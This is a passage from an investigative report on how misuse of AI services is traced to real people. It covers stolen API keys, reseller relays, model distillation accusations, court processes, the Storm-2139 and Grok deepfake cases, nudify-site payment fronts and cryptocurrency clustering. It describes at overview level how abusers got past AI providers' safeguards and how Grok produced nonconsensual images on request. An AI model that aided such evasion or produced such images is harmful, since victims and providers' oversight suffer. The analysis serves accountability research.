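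Both accusers have an interest in the outcome. Moonshot competes with them on price, and Anthropic has used its findings to argue for tighter limits on chip exports to China. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) connects OpenAI's announcement with growing tension between Washington and Beijing over AI. These interests are a good reason to want more than the accusers' own summaries of their records, though they don't make the accusations false.

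DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed reported them, and Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment before the outlet published its story on the White House's accusation in July. China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the joint advisory on 9 September, saying that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

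The second half of the ministry's reply doesn't address the charge of fraudulent accounts and breached terms of service. The companies' silence is weak evidence either way, because a guilty company has reason to keep quiet and an innocent one would struggle to rebut metadata it has never seen.

### When the account holder is not the user

A company can identify an account's owner correctly and still accuse the wrong person. The simplest case is a stolen API key. Anthropic notes that a thief can sell the key, use computing power at the owner's expense, and hide behind the owner's account, because the activity appears in the records as the owner's.

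In the cases Anthropic describes, this confusion could last for weeks. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking hacktivist who targeted European political parties ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and blended the traffic with that of the keys' owners. Microsoft faced the same difficulty with Storm-2139, a network that sold access to image generators using keys stolen from Microsoft's customers.

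A company can sometimes distinguish a thief's use of an API key from the owner's by comparing new activity with old. If a retailer's key has always been used to send customer-service questions from one server, and someone starts using it to send attack code from another country, theft is a better explanation than a change of business. This is much harder when the owner's use is varied or the key is new.

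There is a large market for stolen access. *Inside the underground market for AI access*, by the login security vendor Okta, found sellers offering discounts of 70 to 90 per cent on subscription prices. The sellers get this access by opening fake accounts or taking over real ones.

Shared subscriptions cause a milder version of the problem. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, Chinese AI companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. The name on such an account might belong to a purchasing manager who has never written a prompt. The agencies advise AI companies to compare an account's usage with what its subscription would normally support, and to watch for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage. Those checks can show that an account probably has several users, but they can't identify which of them sent a particular request.

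Resellers cause the most confusion in account records. Anthropic and the US agencies use the name "transfer stations" for services that sell access to American models where the developers don't offer it. All of a station's customers may appear in the developer's records as the same few accounts.

Account records can be misleading because one account may have many users. Anthropic found that an account used to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, at a laboratory associated with a state was a reseller's relay. More than a dozen unrelated customers had used it to exchange tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days, and one of them had written the application in about an hour. An investigator who assumed the account belonged to one person would have attributed all the customers' activity to a single suspect.

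The same mixing affects cases against whole companies. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic moved to a second pool, and some of the accounts were also carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Suppose a reseller has 5,000 fraudulent accounts, each handling 1,000 requests, and spreads every customer's requests evenly across them. A company that sends 1 per cent of the traffic will appear in nearly all of the accounts, even though other customers sent 99 per cent of the requests. The number of exchanges is a better measure of a customer's activity, provided the investigator can tell which customer each exchange belongs to.

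As SCSP points out, finding a relay doesn't prove that all its customers are distilling a model. Some may just want to use a chatbot that isn't sold in their country.

Aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one connection, can remove information that distinguishes one customer from another. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that some of these services automatically obscure user metadata. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes freely available tools that combine many accounts behind a single connection and can hide individual patterns of use from the model's developer. Google recommends that developers analyse the network infrastructure associated with aggregators. This can reveal that a request came through an aggregator, but the developer still needs the aggregator's records to identify the customer.

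When Moonshot allegedly forwarded requests to Claude, the users didn't know which company was receiving their prompts. One of them, whom Anthropic assesses as likely affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records of a single person's movements and asked what he thought was Kimi to look for abnormal behaviour. Moonshot passed the request on through a fraudulent account. Anthropic's account data could lead to the network that ran the account, but only the contents of the request pointed to the user.

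Anthropic can now require identity checks when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country. These checks establish who passed them, but someone else may use the account afterwards. The September report describes a criminal group that took over sessions victims had verified with their own documents. A company that relied on those records would have genuine names and documents but would attribute the group's activity to its victims.

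### What the threat reports disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish threat reports on misuse they have found, in which they often say who they think was behind it. The evidence varies from case to case, even within one report.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) explains much of its reasoning about two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned for producing covert propaganda. Users in both clusters wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs. People in China, where OpenAI doesn't allow access, might do this, but so might many Chinese speakers elsewhere, so this evidence alone supports little more than a guess about location.

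The stronger evidence came from what the users uploaded. Users in the first cluster, which blamed data centres for rising electricity prices, asked ChatGPT to edit work reports that described their objectives and their plans for running social media accounts. OpenAI concluded that they were likely part of a team at a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. Prompts in the second cluster, which criticised American tariffs, repeatedly used terms typical of China's public security system, but OpenAI said it could not establish which institution the users belonged to.

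OpenAI was similarly careful about the extent of the second operation. It could link the ChatGPT accounts to accounts on X that had posted text ChatGPT wrote for those users. This link is strong, and only the company that holds the outputs can easily make it. Another group of X accounts had spread false claims about a leak of ChatGPT data. None of them appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, but they had amplified the first group's posts, and accounts from both groups had quoted the same post within a few hours. OpenAI called them "likely" part of the same network. It also found that one account had shared images with an operation from 2025, but said this was not enough to prove a connection.

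Some investigations start with another company's evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian scam network that the company began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. A lead like this narrows the search before the AI company looks at its own logs, which makes a coincidental match less likely. But the match isn't independent confirmation if the AI company relies on the same phone numbers or addresses that WhatsApp supplied.

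Anthropic's September report sometimes describes people in detail but explains very little about how the company identified them. It says that the operators of GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage group, probably lived in the city of Changsha, and that two were undergraduates at a university in the same province. One had interned at the security company Sangfor and was interviewing for a job at another, QiAnXin. Anthropic doesn't name the students, but their classmates might recognise them from this description. A mistake could therefore harm someone, and readers can't check where the details came from.

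Anthropic is more cautious about the identity of GTG-20006, a Russian group. It says its attribution is "consistent with" public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a hacking group tied to Russian intelligence. Its stated reasons include one operator's language and alias, the group's methods, and its targets, many of which are in Ukraine. The claim is modest because the same evidence could also fit other Russian groups with similar interests.

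Google has sometimes avoided naming anyone. Its February 2026 report on attempts to copy Gemini described the people responsible only as "commercially motivated", as The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* notes. In its May report, Google Threat Intelligence Group said with high confidence that criminals had used an AI model to develop an attack on a system administration tool. The attack's code had a textbook style, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. These features are evidence that AI helped write the code, but they don't identify the criminals. Google doesn't believe that they used its own model, so it had no account to trace.

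Investigators used to suspect a government or a well-funded group when an attack required many skilled people. Anthropic says that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, since a lone hacktivist with stolen keys can use AI to sustain a campaign against several victims at once.

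## Getting a name through the courts

An AI company can search its own records, but police, regulators and victims have to ask for them. A company that has promised its customers privacy will often refuse to give a name unless the law compels it. What the company must hand over depends on who is asking and which country's courts they can use.

### Warrants, subpoenas, lawsuits and foreign requests

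American prosecutors and some agencies can issue a subpoena, usually without asking a judge first. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that covers records at communications companies, lets them use a subpoena to get a subscriber's name and address, connection times, IP addresses and the card or bank account used to pay. These records can link an account to a payer or an internet provider, but a subpoena won't normally produce the prompts.

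Agencies can misuse a power that needs so little approval. The digital rights group EFF reports that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement sent nearly 500 administrative subpoenas to Meta, Google and Twitter between 2018 and 2020. In a February 2026 open letter, EFF says that when a few users challenged such subpoenas in court, the Department of Homeland Security withdrew them before a judge could rule. Users can only challenge a subpoena they know about, so it matters whether the company tells them.

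To get a warrant, investigators must persuade a judge that they have probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to think the search will turn up evidence of a crime. A warrant can reach the content of an account. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) quotes OpenAI's policy, which says this content includes the text and files input to and output from its services.

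Victims and companies can sue, though they can't apply for search warrants. In the United States, someone who doesn't know a wrongdoer's name can sue "John Doe" and ask the judge for permission to subpoena companies that may have it. The Stored Communications Act generally stops communications companies from giving a private litigant the contents of a customer's messages, so these subpoenas are more likely to produce account details than prompts. If the case concerns anonymous speech, many American courts first require the plaintiff to show some evidence for the claim. English courts can order a company that has become mixed up in someone else's wrongdoing to identify the wrongdoer. Elena, the student in the earlier example, could seek such an order against the message board if an English court had power over it.

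The plaintiff also has to notify people whose names and addresses are unknown. Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026), a notice to five John Does in a malware case, tells them that a federal court in Florida has allowed electronic service, including through the notice itself. They generally have 21 days to respond. If they don't, the plaintiff can ask the court for a default judgment against them.

When the records are in another country, police can ask their government to send a request under a mutual legal assistance treaty. The foreign authorities then get the data through their own courts, which often takes months. Since October 2022, an agreement between Britain and the United States has let British authorities send certain orders directly to American companies, but only for offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years.

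### When the records have gone

A court can't recover a record that no longer exists. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) against the Storm-2139 network, the company's Azure OpenAI Service keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days. It keeps none for customers with permission to switch off abuse monitoring. If a victim discovers an image six weeks after it was generated, the company may still have the account details but not the prompt.

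American investigators can require a communications company to preserve existing records for 90 days while they seek a warrant or other order, and can renew the requirement for another 90. A judge can also override a company's deletion policy. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*, a court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The obligation ended that September.

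Identifying a person may require records from several companies, which don't all keep them for the same length of time. Suppose an AI company keeps IP addresses for a year, but an internet provider keeps records of who used each address for only six months. A subpoena served on the AI company eight months after the misuse would produce an address that the provider can no longer match to a subscriber.

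### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft's investigation of the Storm-2139 network began in late July 2024, when it noticed that someone was using its customers' stolen keys to make prohibited images. The network's users sent requests to DALL·E through a simple page in a program called de3u. A relay server added the stolen keys and passed the requests to Azure. Microsoft says the network made thousands of harmful images, including fake intimate images of celebrities.

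Azure's records pointed to the keys' owners, but the relay had better information about the real users. It saved the images to a computer at an Amazon address in Virginia and logged the prompts. Those copies could have lasted beyond Azure's 30-day limit, and an American court could have ordered their disclosure. Microsoft doesn't say whether it obtained them.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. It argued that the court had jurisdiction partly because the defendants had used web addresses ending in .org and .net, and the organisations that manage those endings are based in the state. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction that allowed Microsoft to seize a website the defendants' network relied on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* says this first filing helped the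 company gather more information about the operation.

After the court unsealed the papers in January 2025, people in channels Microsoft was monitoring began to speculate about who the John Does were. Some posted the names and personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, sometimes with photographs. The lawyers also received emails from suspected members who blamed others. One email, dated 11 January, said that "drago" was the person Microsoft wanted and was selling Azure access. Another described a relay with more than 3,500 users and listed several aliases, including "asakuri".

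On 27 February, Microsoft filed a proposed amended complaint that named four people. It made these allegations about them:

| Person and alias | Where they appeared to live | Alleged role |
|---|---|---|
| Arian Yadegarnia, "Fiz" | Iran | Controlled the de3u web page, its source code and stolen Azure keys |
| Alan Krysiak, "Drago" | United Kingdom | Had access to relay domains, stolen credentials and a version of the relay that worked with Azure and other services |
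| Ricky Yuen, "cg-dot" | Hong Kong | Had access to a version of the relay for Google's cloud, and to what appeared to be stolen Google keys |
| Phát Phùng Tấn, "Asakuri" | Vietnam | Controlled relay domains, stolen credentials and a version of the relay that worked with Azure and other services |

The accusations against the four differ. Microsoft's claim under the main US hacking law, that the defendants broke into Azure, covers Yadegarnia, Krysiak and Tấn but not Yuen. In the filing, Microsoft matches only Yadegarnia to one of the original John Does. It had also identified Doe 2, who lived in Illinois, but dropped its claims against that person to avoid complications if criminal proceedings followed. It withheld the name of someone in Florida for a similar reason, so the public couldn't identify the two people whom American police could most easily arrest.

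Microsoft divides the network into creators who built the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users who made the images. Many providers offered different levels of service at different prices, so they are resellers as this report uses the term. The amended complaint lists seven users, all unnamed. Microsoft says four of them made intimate images of celebrities, while the other three gained access unlawfully but did not appear to make prohibited content.

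The suit produced the names of people who supplied the tools, but not of anyone accused only of using them. One likely reason is that suppliers need customers to find them and come back, so they publish code, run websites and keep the same alias. A customer can use the service without leaving much of a public trace.

### Rivals' tips and a leaked first name

The emails to Microsoft's lawyers are weak evidence on their own. A member of the network might know who "drago" was, but might also want to ruin a competitor or draw attention away from himself. Suppose a rival would accuse Drago 60 per cent of the time if Drago were responsible and 50 per cent of the time if he were not. The tip would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and would raise the probability that Drago was responsible from 25 per cent to only about 29 per cent.

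Several tips that agree aren't necessarily much more useful than one, because the senders may have read the same discussion thread or, by the time of the January emails, the court papers. A tip is more useful if it includes something Microsoft can check and the public doesn't know, such as a payment account or a server address. If the records at that address match the stolen keys, the case no longer depends on the informer's honesty.

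The leaked name has a different weakness, which is that many people share it. A post on a discussion board claimed that "Fiz" had revealed the first name Arian on two coding services, and another post linked to a LinkedIn profile with that name in its address. Even if Arian is Fiz's real first name, if 200 people called Arian had the right skills and no other evidence separated them, each would have a one in 200 chance of being Fiz. The profile that Microsoft reproduced belongs to a programming student in Iran and has no posts or followers, so it offers little to compare with Fiz's activity.

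Microsoft may have had much better evidence. It says it learned who Fiz was through "investigation and discovery", and discovery can include account records from other companies. But it hasn't published what connects the LinkedIn profile to the person who controlled de3u, so readers can't tell whether the leaked name led to the identification or matched a name Microsoft already had.

Microsoft said in February 2025 that it was preparing criminal referrals to American and foreign authorities. A referral asks the authorities to investigate, and they may decide not to. In its account of the case, the company reports no arrest or final judgment.

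Microsoft could win a judgment without the court testing its evidence. In *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 1-18* (2014), an earlier case in the same court, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, a judge entered a default judgment and a permanent injunction against a named man. When a defendant doesn't respond, American courts generally treat the plaintiff's factual allegations about liability as admitted, so nobody cross-examines the investigator who connected the alias to the name.

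### A warrant for two ChatGPT conversations

In October 2025, a court in Maine unsealed the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI user data, according to *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, 2025). Investigators at the Department of Homeland Security were trying to identify the administrator of several dark web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. An undercover agent had been chatting with the administrator, who mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and the answers.

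The government used those exchanges to ask OpenAI which account they came from. It also asked for the names, addresses, payment data and other conversations linked to that account. OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet, and the authorities arrested a suspect.

This was a search of the whole service for a match, but Pfefferkorn thinks a false match was very unlikely because the request specified one prompt and two long responses. A chatbot can word a long response in a huge number of ways. For example, if a response contains 40 independent points where the model is equally likely to choose either of two wordings, an unrelated user who enters the same prompt has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting exactly the same response. Even if all 800 million of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time had tried it once, the expected number of coincidental matches would be less than 0.001.

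The calculation applies to the account that received the answer. If the administrator had copied the text from someone else, the warrant would have led to that person instead. A search based on a short or common prompt would be much less reliable, because thousands of people might have typed it. Pfefferkorn compares this with warrants for everyone who searched Google for a particular address, which might identify an arsonist as well as party guests and a pizza delivery driver.

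The ChatGPT data may have played a smaller role in identifying the administrator than the headline of heise online's *Precedent* suggests. He had also told the undercover agent about his health checks, his years in Germany and his family's military service, and investigators appear to have found him from those details without OpenAI's help. The contents of the spreadsheet are not public, but its main value may have been to confirm that a man investigators already suspected had written the messages.

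In December 2025, former federal prosecutor Damien Diggs predicted "a lot more warrants" like the one in this case, *U.S. v. Hoehner* (Winston & Strawn, *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence*, 2025). OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024, about twice as many as in the first half. Pfefferkorn (2026) said in a March lecture that as chatbots remember more about their users, the companies' logs become a more complete record of a person's life and more valuable to the police.

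Investigators also use these warrants when they already know who the suspect is. Court Watch's *FBI got Grok to hand over prompts used to create nonconsensual porn* describes a search warrant served on X, the social network whose chatbot is Grok. The FBI wanted the prompts that a man had allegedly used to make more than 200 sexual videos of a woman he knew. It was already investigating him over claims that he had harassed and threatened her husband, and the prompts could help show what he had done.

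The rules for searching every user's chats are unclear. Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* calls the law on access to these records unsettled. OpenAI's policy, as Pfefferkorn quotes it, requires a request to "unambiguously identify the user account(s)", but she asks how the company would apply this to a prompt that several people had entered. She also worries about warrants based on prompts about protests or abortion. A company can prevent such searches by keeping less data. Google stopped storing Android users' location history after receiving many warrants for it. An AI company that did the same with prompts would protect innocent users but also lose records that could identify an abuser.

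### Grok images and British police

British police have had less success with X. In several cases involving intimate images made with Grok, they have been unable to identify or prosecute suspects, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Deepfake Victims Left Without Justice* (29 September 2026). The victims include the Welsh presenter Jess Davies. In *Grok deepfakes* (2026), she describes three days at the end of 2025 when her feed filled with women's anger and with images that Grok had made of women without their consent.

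Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, explains that users could ask Grok on X to undress the people in photographs. Many of these requests were public replies, so anyone could see which account had made them. The police needed X's records to find out who was behind the account.

IBTimes UK says that victims reported that requests to X went unanswered, and that some users were anonymous or overseas. Its October follow-up, *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026), repeats these claims but relies on the September report, so it isn't independent confirmation. How much X's alleged silence matters depends on what the police sent, because a company can lawfully ignore an informal request even where it would have to obey a court order.

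In January 2026, X said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X can close an account without knowing who holds it, but a prosecutor has to know whom to charge. X issued another long statement in November, after Oregon and Virginia sued X's owner, SpaceX, over Grok images. In it, X responded to the two states but did not explain what had happened to the British requests.

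The law may have made these cases harder. When users posted the images in the winter of 2025–26, the maximum sentence in England and Wales for sharing an intimate image of an adult without consent was two years. The agreement with the United States requires a maximum sentence of at least three years, so police investigating that offence alone could not use the agreement's direct orders. They could use the slower treaty process or ask X to help voluntarily. American law generally allows a company to give foreign police subscriber details without an American warrant, but not the contents of messages.

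The British government can require internet providers to keep connection records for up to 12 months. Records for an image from the last days of December 2025 could therefore expire by the end of December 2026. If X supplied an IP address after that, the provider might no longer be able to tell whose connection it was.

American police have an advantage when the images show children. US law requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they become aware of to the CyberTipline, a national reporting system, and to preserve what they report for a year. Companies have no equivalent duty for intimate images of adults. In July 2026, xAI, Grok's developer, sued a man whom it accused of using fake accounts to make abusive images of children. The suit also concerns images of adults, according to Moon's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*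 (2026). According to IBTimes UK's *xAI Sues Grok User Already Charged with CSAM* (2026), prosecutors had already charged the man after reports helped to start a criminal investigation, so xAI didn't need the suit to find out who he was.

Others dispute how helpful the company has been. A proposed class action by young girls accuses X and xAI of obstructing police investigations into images of children made with Grok, according to Ars Technica's *Lawsuit* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Man Dies by Suicide After Using Grok AI* (2026) says the plaintiffs also accuse xAI of failing to provide key evidence. These are allegations, as are xAI's claims against its user.

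### The New Hampshire robocall

A much earlier case shows that identifying the right person does not guarantee a conviction. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in which a voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's urged them to save their vote for November. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who had nothing to do with the call.

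Investigators traced the calls through the companies that had carried them, rather than relying on the displayed number. Each phone company knows which company passed a call to it, so an industry tracing group could work backwards from the voters' phones to Lingo Telecom, which had put the calls on the network. Lingo's customer was Life Corporation, a Texas company. New Hampshire's attorney general named both companies on 6 February, just over two weeks after the calls.

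This showed how the calls had reached voters, but the public still did not know who had ordered them. Later that month, Paul Carpenter, a magician in New Orleans, told NBC News that the political consultant Steve Kramer had paid him to make the recording. Carpenter had text messages and payment records to support his account. Kramer admitted responsibility within days. He had worked for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, but said he had acted alone to warn people about AI. Phillips's campaign denied any knowledge of the calls.

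A security company's analysis had suggested that the voice came from software made by ElevenLabs. This helped explain how the recording was made, but it was a witness who had messages and payment records who publicly identified Kramer.

In September 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone services, fined Kramer $6 million for breaking the rules against misleading caller ID. Lingo had agreed to pay $1 million the previous month. New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but in June 2025 a jury acquitted him on all 22 counts.

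Kramer had admitted arranging the calls, so the trial was about whether his actions amounted to the crimes charged. His lawyer argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national Democratic Party had not approved it. The defence also said that Kramer had not impersonated a candidate, since Biden had not entered the primary and was not named in the message. The FCC's case concerned the false phone number, and the agency could impose its fine without persuading a jury beyond reasonable doubt.

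After the acquittal, Kramer said he would not pay the FCC fine. If someone refuses to pay a fine of this kind, the US government has to sue to collect it, and the defendant can contest the facts again in court.

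## Payment trails

A vendor can run a website under an alias with a disposable email address. But to get paid in ordinary money, the vendor usually has to give a real name to a bank or payment company, because the law requires these companies to check who their customers are. Their records can identify the person who paid for an abusive image and the person who received the money, but identifying one doesn't automatically identify the other.

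### How a card payment works

Suppose one of the students in Elena's case buys $10 of credits from a nudify site. The site's payment page sends the card details to a processor, a company such as Stripe that handles payments for merchants. The processor passes the request to the merchant's bank, which sends it through a card network such as Visa to the bank that issued the card. If that bank approves, the approval returns along the same route in a second or two. Over the next few days, the money, minus fees, moves to the seller's merchant account.

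Each company on this route checks only its own customer:

| Company | Whose identity it checks | What it can see of the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Bank that issued the card | The cardholder | Amount, time, and the merchant's name and type of business |
| Processor or merchant's bank | The merchant and, for a company, the people who own or control it | Amount, time, card details, and what the merchant claims to sell |
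| Online marketplace | Its sellers | The product the seller listed |
| Cryptocurrency exchange | Its account holders | Amount, time, and the address that sent or received the coins |

The vendor may see only a few digits of the card number and whatever name the buyer typed, while the buyer sees only the business name on the bank statement. Investigators can connect the buyer to the vendor through the transaction's reference number. If they start from the buyer's bank, they can find the merchant account and ask the processor who owns it. They can also start from the merchant account and find every card used to pay into it.

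As in Elena's case, the cardholder still may not be the user.

### Sales disguised as something else

Most large payment companies ban the sale of nonconsensual sexual images, and many ban pornography altogether. Nudify vendors therefore often send buyers to a redirect site, which passes the payment on and looks to the processor like an ordinary shop selling something harmless.

*AnyDream* (2023), by the nonprofit investigative journalism group Bellingcat, examines a Californian image generator that customers used to make fake pornography of real women. When they clicked to pay, AnyDream sent them to Hire Afar, a site presented as a network for remote workers, and from there to Stripe. The redirect disguised what customers were buying, but the Stripe account was in the name of AnyDream's founder. He also took payments through PayPal at a personal email address, and PayPal's website displayed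 his name and photograph to anyone who entered that address.

AnyDream told Bellingcat that the founder had left and that new owners, who had taken over in November, kept his name on the Stripe account by mistake. But the redirect was already running by 10 October. In the middle of that month, an account that Bellingcat attributes to the founder called it "my temporary solution". So even if new owners later took over, the evidence suggests he was involved when the disguise was set up.

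Stripe deleted the account after Bellingcat asked about it. In a Reddit post that Bellingcat also attributes to the founder, he said the business took in $10,000 a month, all through Stripe. If so, Stripe's records alone covered almost every sale and could have identified many of the customers too.

### ClothOff and the video game keys

CBS News' *AI "nudify" sites lack transparency, researcher says* reports that ClothOff, one of the most popular nudify sites, sent payments through fake websites that appeared to sell flowers or photography lessons. PayPal said it had banned ClothOff a year earlier and shut down the redirect sites' accounts whenever it found them, but ClothOff often created new ones.

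In February 2024, Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* linked ClothOff to three similar services, Nudify, Undress and DrawNudes. Some of the evidence came from the sites' design and servers, but a stronger link was that ClothOff and DrawNudes both collected cryptocurrency through a Coinbase account called "ClothOffAI". Unrelated vendors might buy the same website template, but a shared account probably means that the services had a common owner or had hired the same agent to collect payments.

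ClothOff's payment trail led to Vitalii Ionov, a Russian entrepreneur who lives in Valencia. ClothOff's sales staff, whom it called "dealers", told buyers to purchase an activation code for a video game from BestGameSale, a seller on the marketplace G2A. ClothOff then added credits to the buyer's account. BestGameSale gave its company as Aurora Borealis, which is registered in Delaware and has Ionov as its chief executive.

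Bellingcat found a second G2A account that sold some of the same keys under identical titles. It belonged to Battlekeys, a New Zealand company in which Ionov held 96 of the 100 shares as of 2023. G2A suspended both accounts and said it was reporting them to the authorities. Neither Ionov nor his companies answered Bellingcat's questions.

The dealers directed customers to one seller of game keys, BestGameSale, which suggests that the company was passing on the money. If the dealers were simply accepting keys as payment and reselling them, which is easy to do, customers could have bought the keys at any shop. This doesn't show that everyone at BestGameSale knew what the money was for.

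The second account is good evidence that Ionov was behind both sellers, but weak evidence that he knew about the fake nudes. Bellingcat noticed it because its listings matched the first account's, and two sellers with identical listings may well have the same owner whether or not either works for ClothOff. Bellingcat treats both accounts as collecting money for ClothOff, but the buyer instructions it describes lead to BestGameSale.

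### The companies and the people

Bellingcat also followed the company names shown on the four services' websites and payment pages. Those names and the G2A accounts led to businesses in at least six countries.

| Company | Link to the network | Person in the records | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora Borealis (Delaware) | Listed by the G2A seller that ClothOff's dealers recommended | Ionov, chief executive | What he knew about the sales |
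| Battlekeys (New Zealand) | Listed by a G2A seller with identical products | Ionov, majority shareholder | Whether ClothOff's dealers sent buyers to it |
| GG Technology (UK) | Named on DrawNudes and a payment page | A Ukrainian man, sole director | Whether he ran it or only signed the papers |
| Itai Tech (UK) | Named on Undress and Nudify, and on older versions of ClothOff sites | A woman from Latvia, sole owner | The same |
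| BS Europe (Estonia) | Named on ClothOff's main site | Serhii Cheromush, sole owner | Whether ClothOff used the name without permission |
| Golden Falcon (United Arab Emirates) | Named on payment pages | None found, because the register is closed | Who owns it |

A G2A seller's profile is better evidence than a name at the bottom of a web page, because G2A says it verifies and audits the businesses that sell on its marketplace, while anyone can type a company's name on a website. A video game site connected to the network listed the Cyprus branch of the accounting firm Ernst & Young, which said it had no relationship with any of the companies involved. CBS News visited a Buenos Aires address that ClothOff gave as its own and found the office of a YouTube channel whose staff had never heard of ClothOff.

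Cheromush says this happened to him. In February 2025, a year after the article appeared, he told Bellingcat that ClothOff was using his company's name "without authorization" and that the company had never owned the sites or taken money from their users. He also said he had helped the *Guardian* identify the people responsible. Bellingcat added his response to the article. His explanation is consistent with the published evidence, because Bellingcat found the company's name on ClothOff's site but doesn't describe any payment that reached BS Europe.

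Official registers have a weakness too. When the two British companies were set up, the UK register generally accepted directors' names without checking their identities. Bellingcat compared the names, ages and countries in the filings with social media profiles and found people who matched. Even if those were the right people, someone else may have paid them to sign. Bellingcat concludes only that real people "have lent their names, and even their companies" to the services, not that they ran them.

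The *Guardian* published its own investigation two weeks after Bellingcat's. It traced payments for ClothOff to Texture Oasis, a London company that claimed to sell products for architects and had copied text on its website from a legitimate business. It also named a brother and sister in Belarus as linked to the app. The brother denied any connection. The payments are strong evidence that Texture Oasis was a front, but because a front hides who is behind a transaction, the case against the siblings needs other evidence.

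An insider can sometimes help identify the people behind a service. In 2025, *Der Spiegel* reported on documents and an account from a whistleblower who said they had worked for ClothOff. According to the magazine, the operation had a budget of about €3 million and had bought ten competing services. The magazine also identified four people who seemed to be at the centre of the business. A ClothOff spokesperson denied knowing them.

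A former employee may know who gave the orders, which bank records usually don't show, but may have met only some of the managers. As with the tips in the Storm-2139 case, the employee's account is stronger evidence if outsiders can check it against documents. The spokesperson's denial is weak evidence by itself, because an operator who wanted to stay hidden would say the same thing.

### Following cryptocurrency

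Card companies' bans push nudify vendors towards cryptocurrency, and Bellingcat found Nudify telling customers how to buy it. Bitcoin payments are less anonymous than many people assume, because every transaction is kept in a public ledger, the blockchain, which anyone can download. The ledger contains amounts, times and addresses, which work somewhat like account numbers, but no names. One person can have thousands of addresses.

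Analysts begin by working out which addresses have the same owner. Suppose a vendor has received 0.3 bitcoin at one address and 0.4 at another, and wants to pay 0.6 for a server. The payment has to draw on both addresses and be signed with each one's secret key, so one person or company probably controls both. Analysts put the two in a cluster, then add any address later used with either of them to make a payment.

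This rule can mislead analysts in two well-known cases. Privacy software can combine payments from unrelated people in one transaction, so the addresses have different owners. Exchanges and other companies that hold coins for customers may pool the deposits of a thousand strangers and spend them together. The company does control all the addresses, as the rule predicts, but an analyst who took the cluster for a single customer would treat those strangers as one person.

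A second rule concerns change. The vendor in the example has put in 0.7 bitcoin and spent 0.6, so about 0.1 comes back, usually to a new address that the vendor also controls. The analyst has to guess which of the receiving addresses is the vendor's. In *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013), Sarah Meiklejohn and colleagues estimated that a simple way of guessing was wrong about 13 per cent of the time, and a much stricter version about 0.17 per cent.

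Even at the lower error rate of 0.17 per cent, an analyst who makes 1,000 such guesses to build a large cluster has about an 82 per cent chance (1 − 0.9983¹⁰⁰⁰) of getting at least one wrong, if the errors are independent. One wrong guess can merge two large clusters and lead the analyst to attribute everything in one to the owner of the other. Meiklejohn and colleagues ran into this problem when their method joined several big services, including an exchange and the drug market Silk Road, into one enormous cluster.

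Many payments now use stablecoins, tokens designed to keep the value of a dollar, on networks where each payment draws on only one address. Analysts therefore can't link addresses there by finding payments that draw on several at once. They can instead look for addresses that send money to the same deposit address at an exchange, since exchanges usually assign each deposit address to a single customer.

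Investigators are most likely to get a name from a cryptocurrency exchange. Someone who wants to turn coins into ordinary money usually has to sell them through a company that checks its customers' identities, and a court can order that company to say who holds the account. Police sometimes get the records by seizing the exchange. The Block (2020) reported that, in a money laundering case unrelated to AI, the FBI found a Russian rapper's personal email address in a seized database of users of the exchange BTC-e, which helped it build its case against him.

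But the exchange customer who sells the bitcoin may not be the vendor. If the vendor pays a programmer in bitcoin and the programmer sells the coins there, the trail ends at the programmer's account. The ledger shows the transfer, but not whether the coins went to another person or to another of the vendor's own addresses.

### The error rate in *United States v. Sterlingov*

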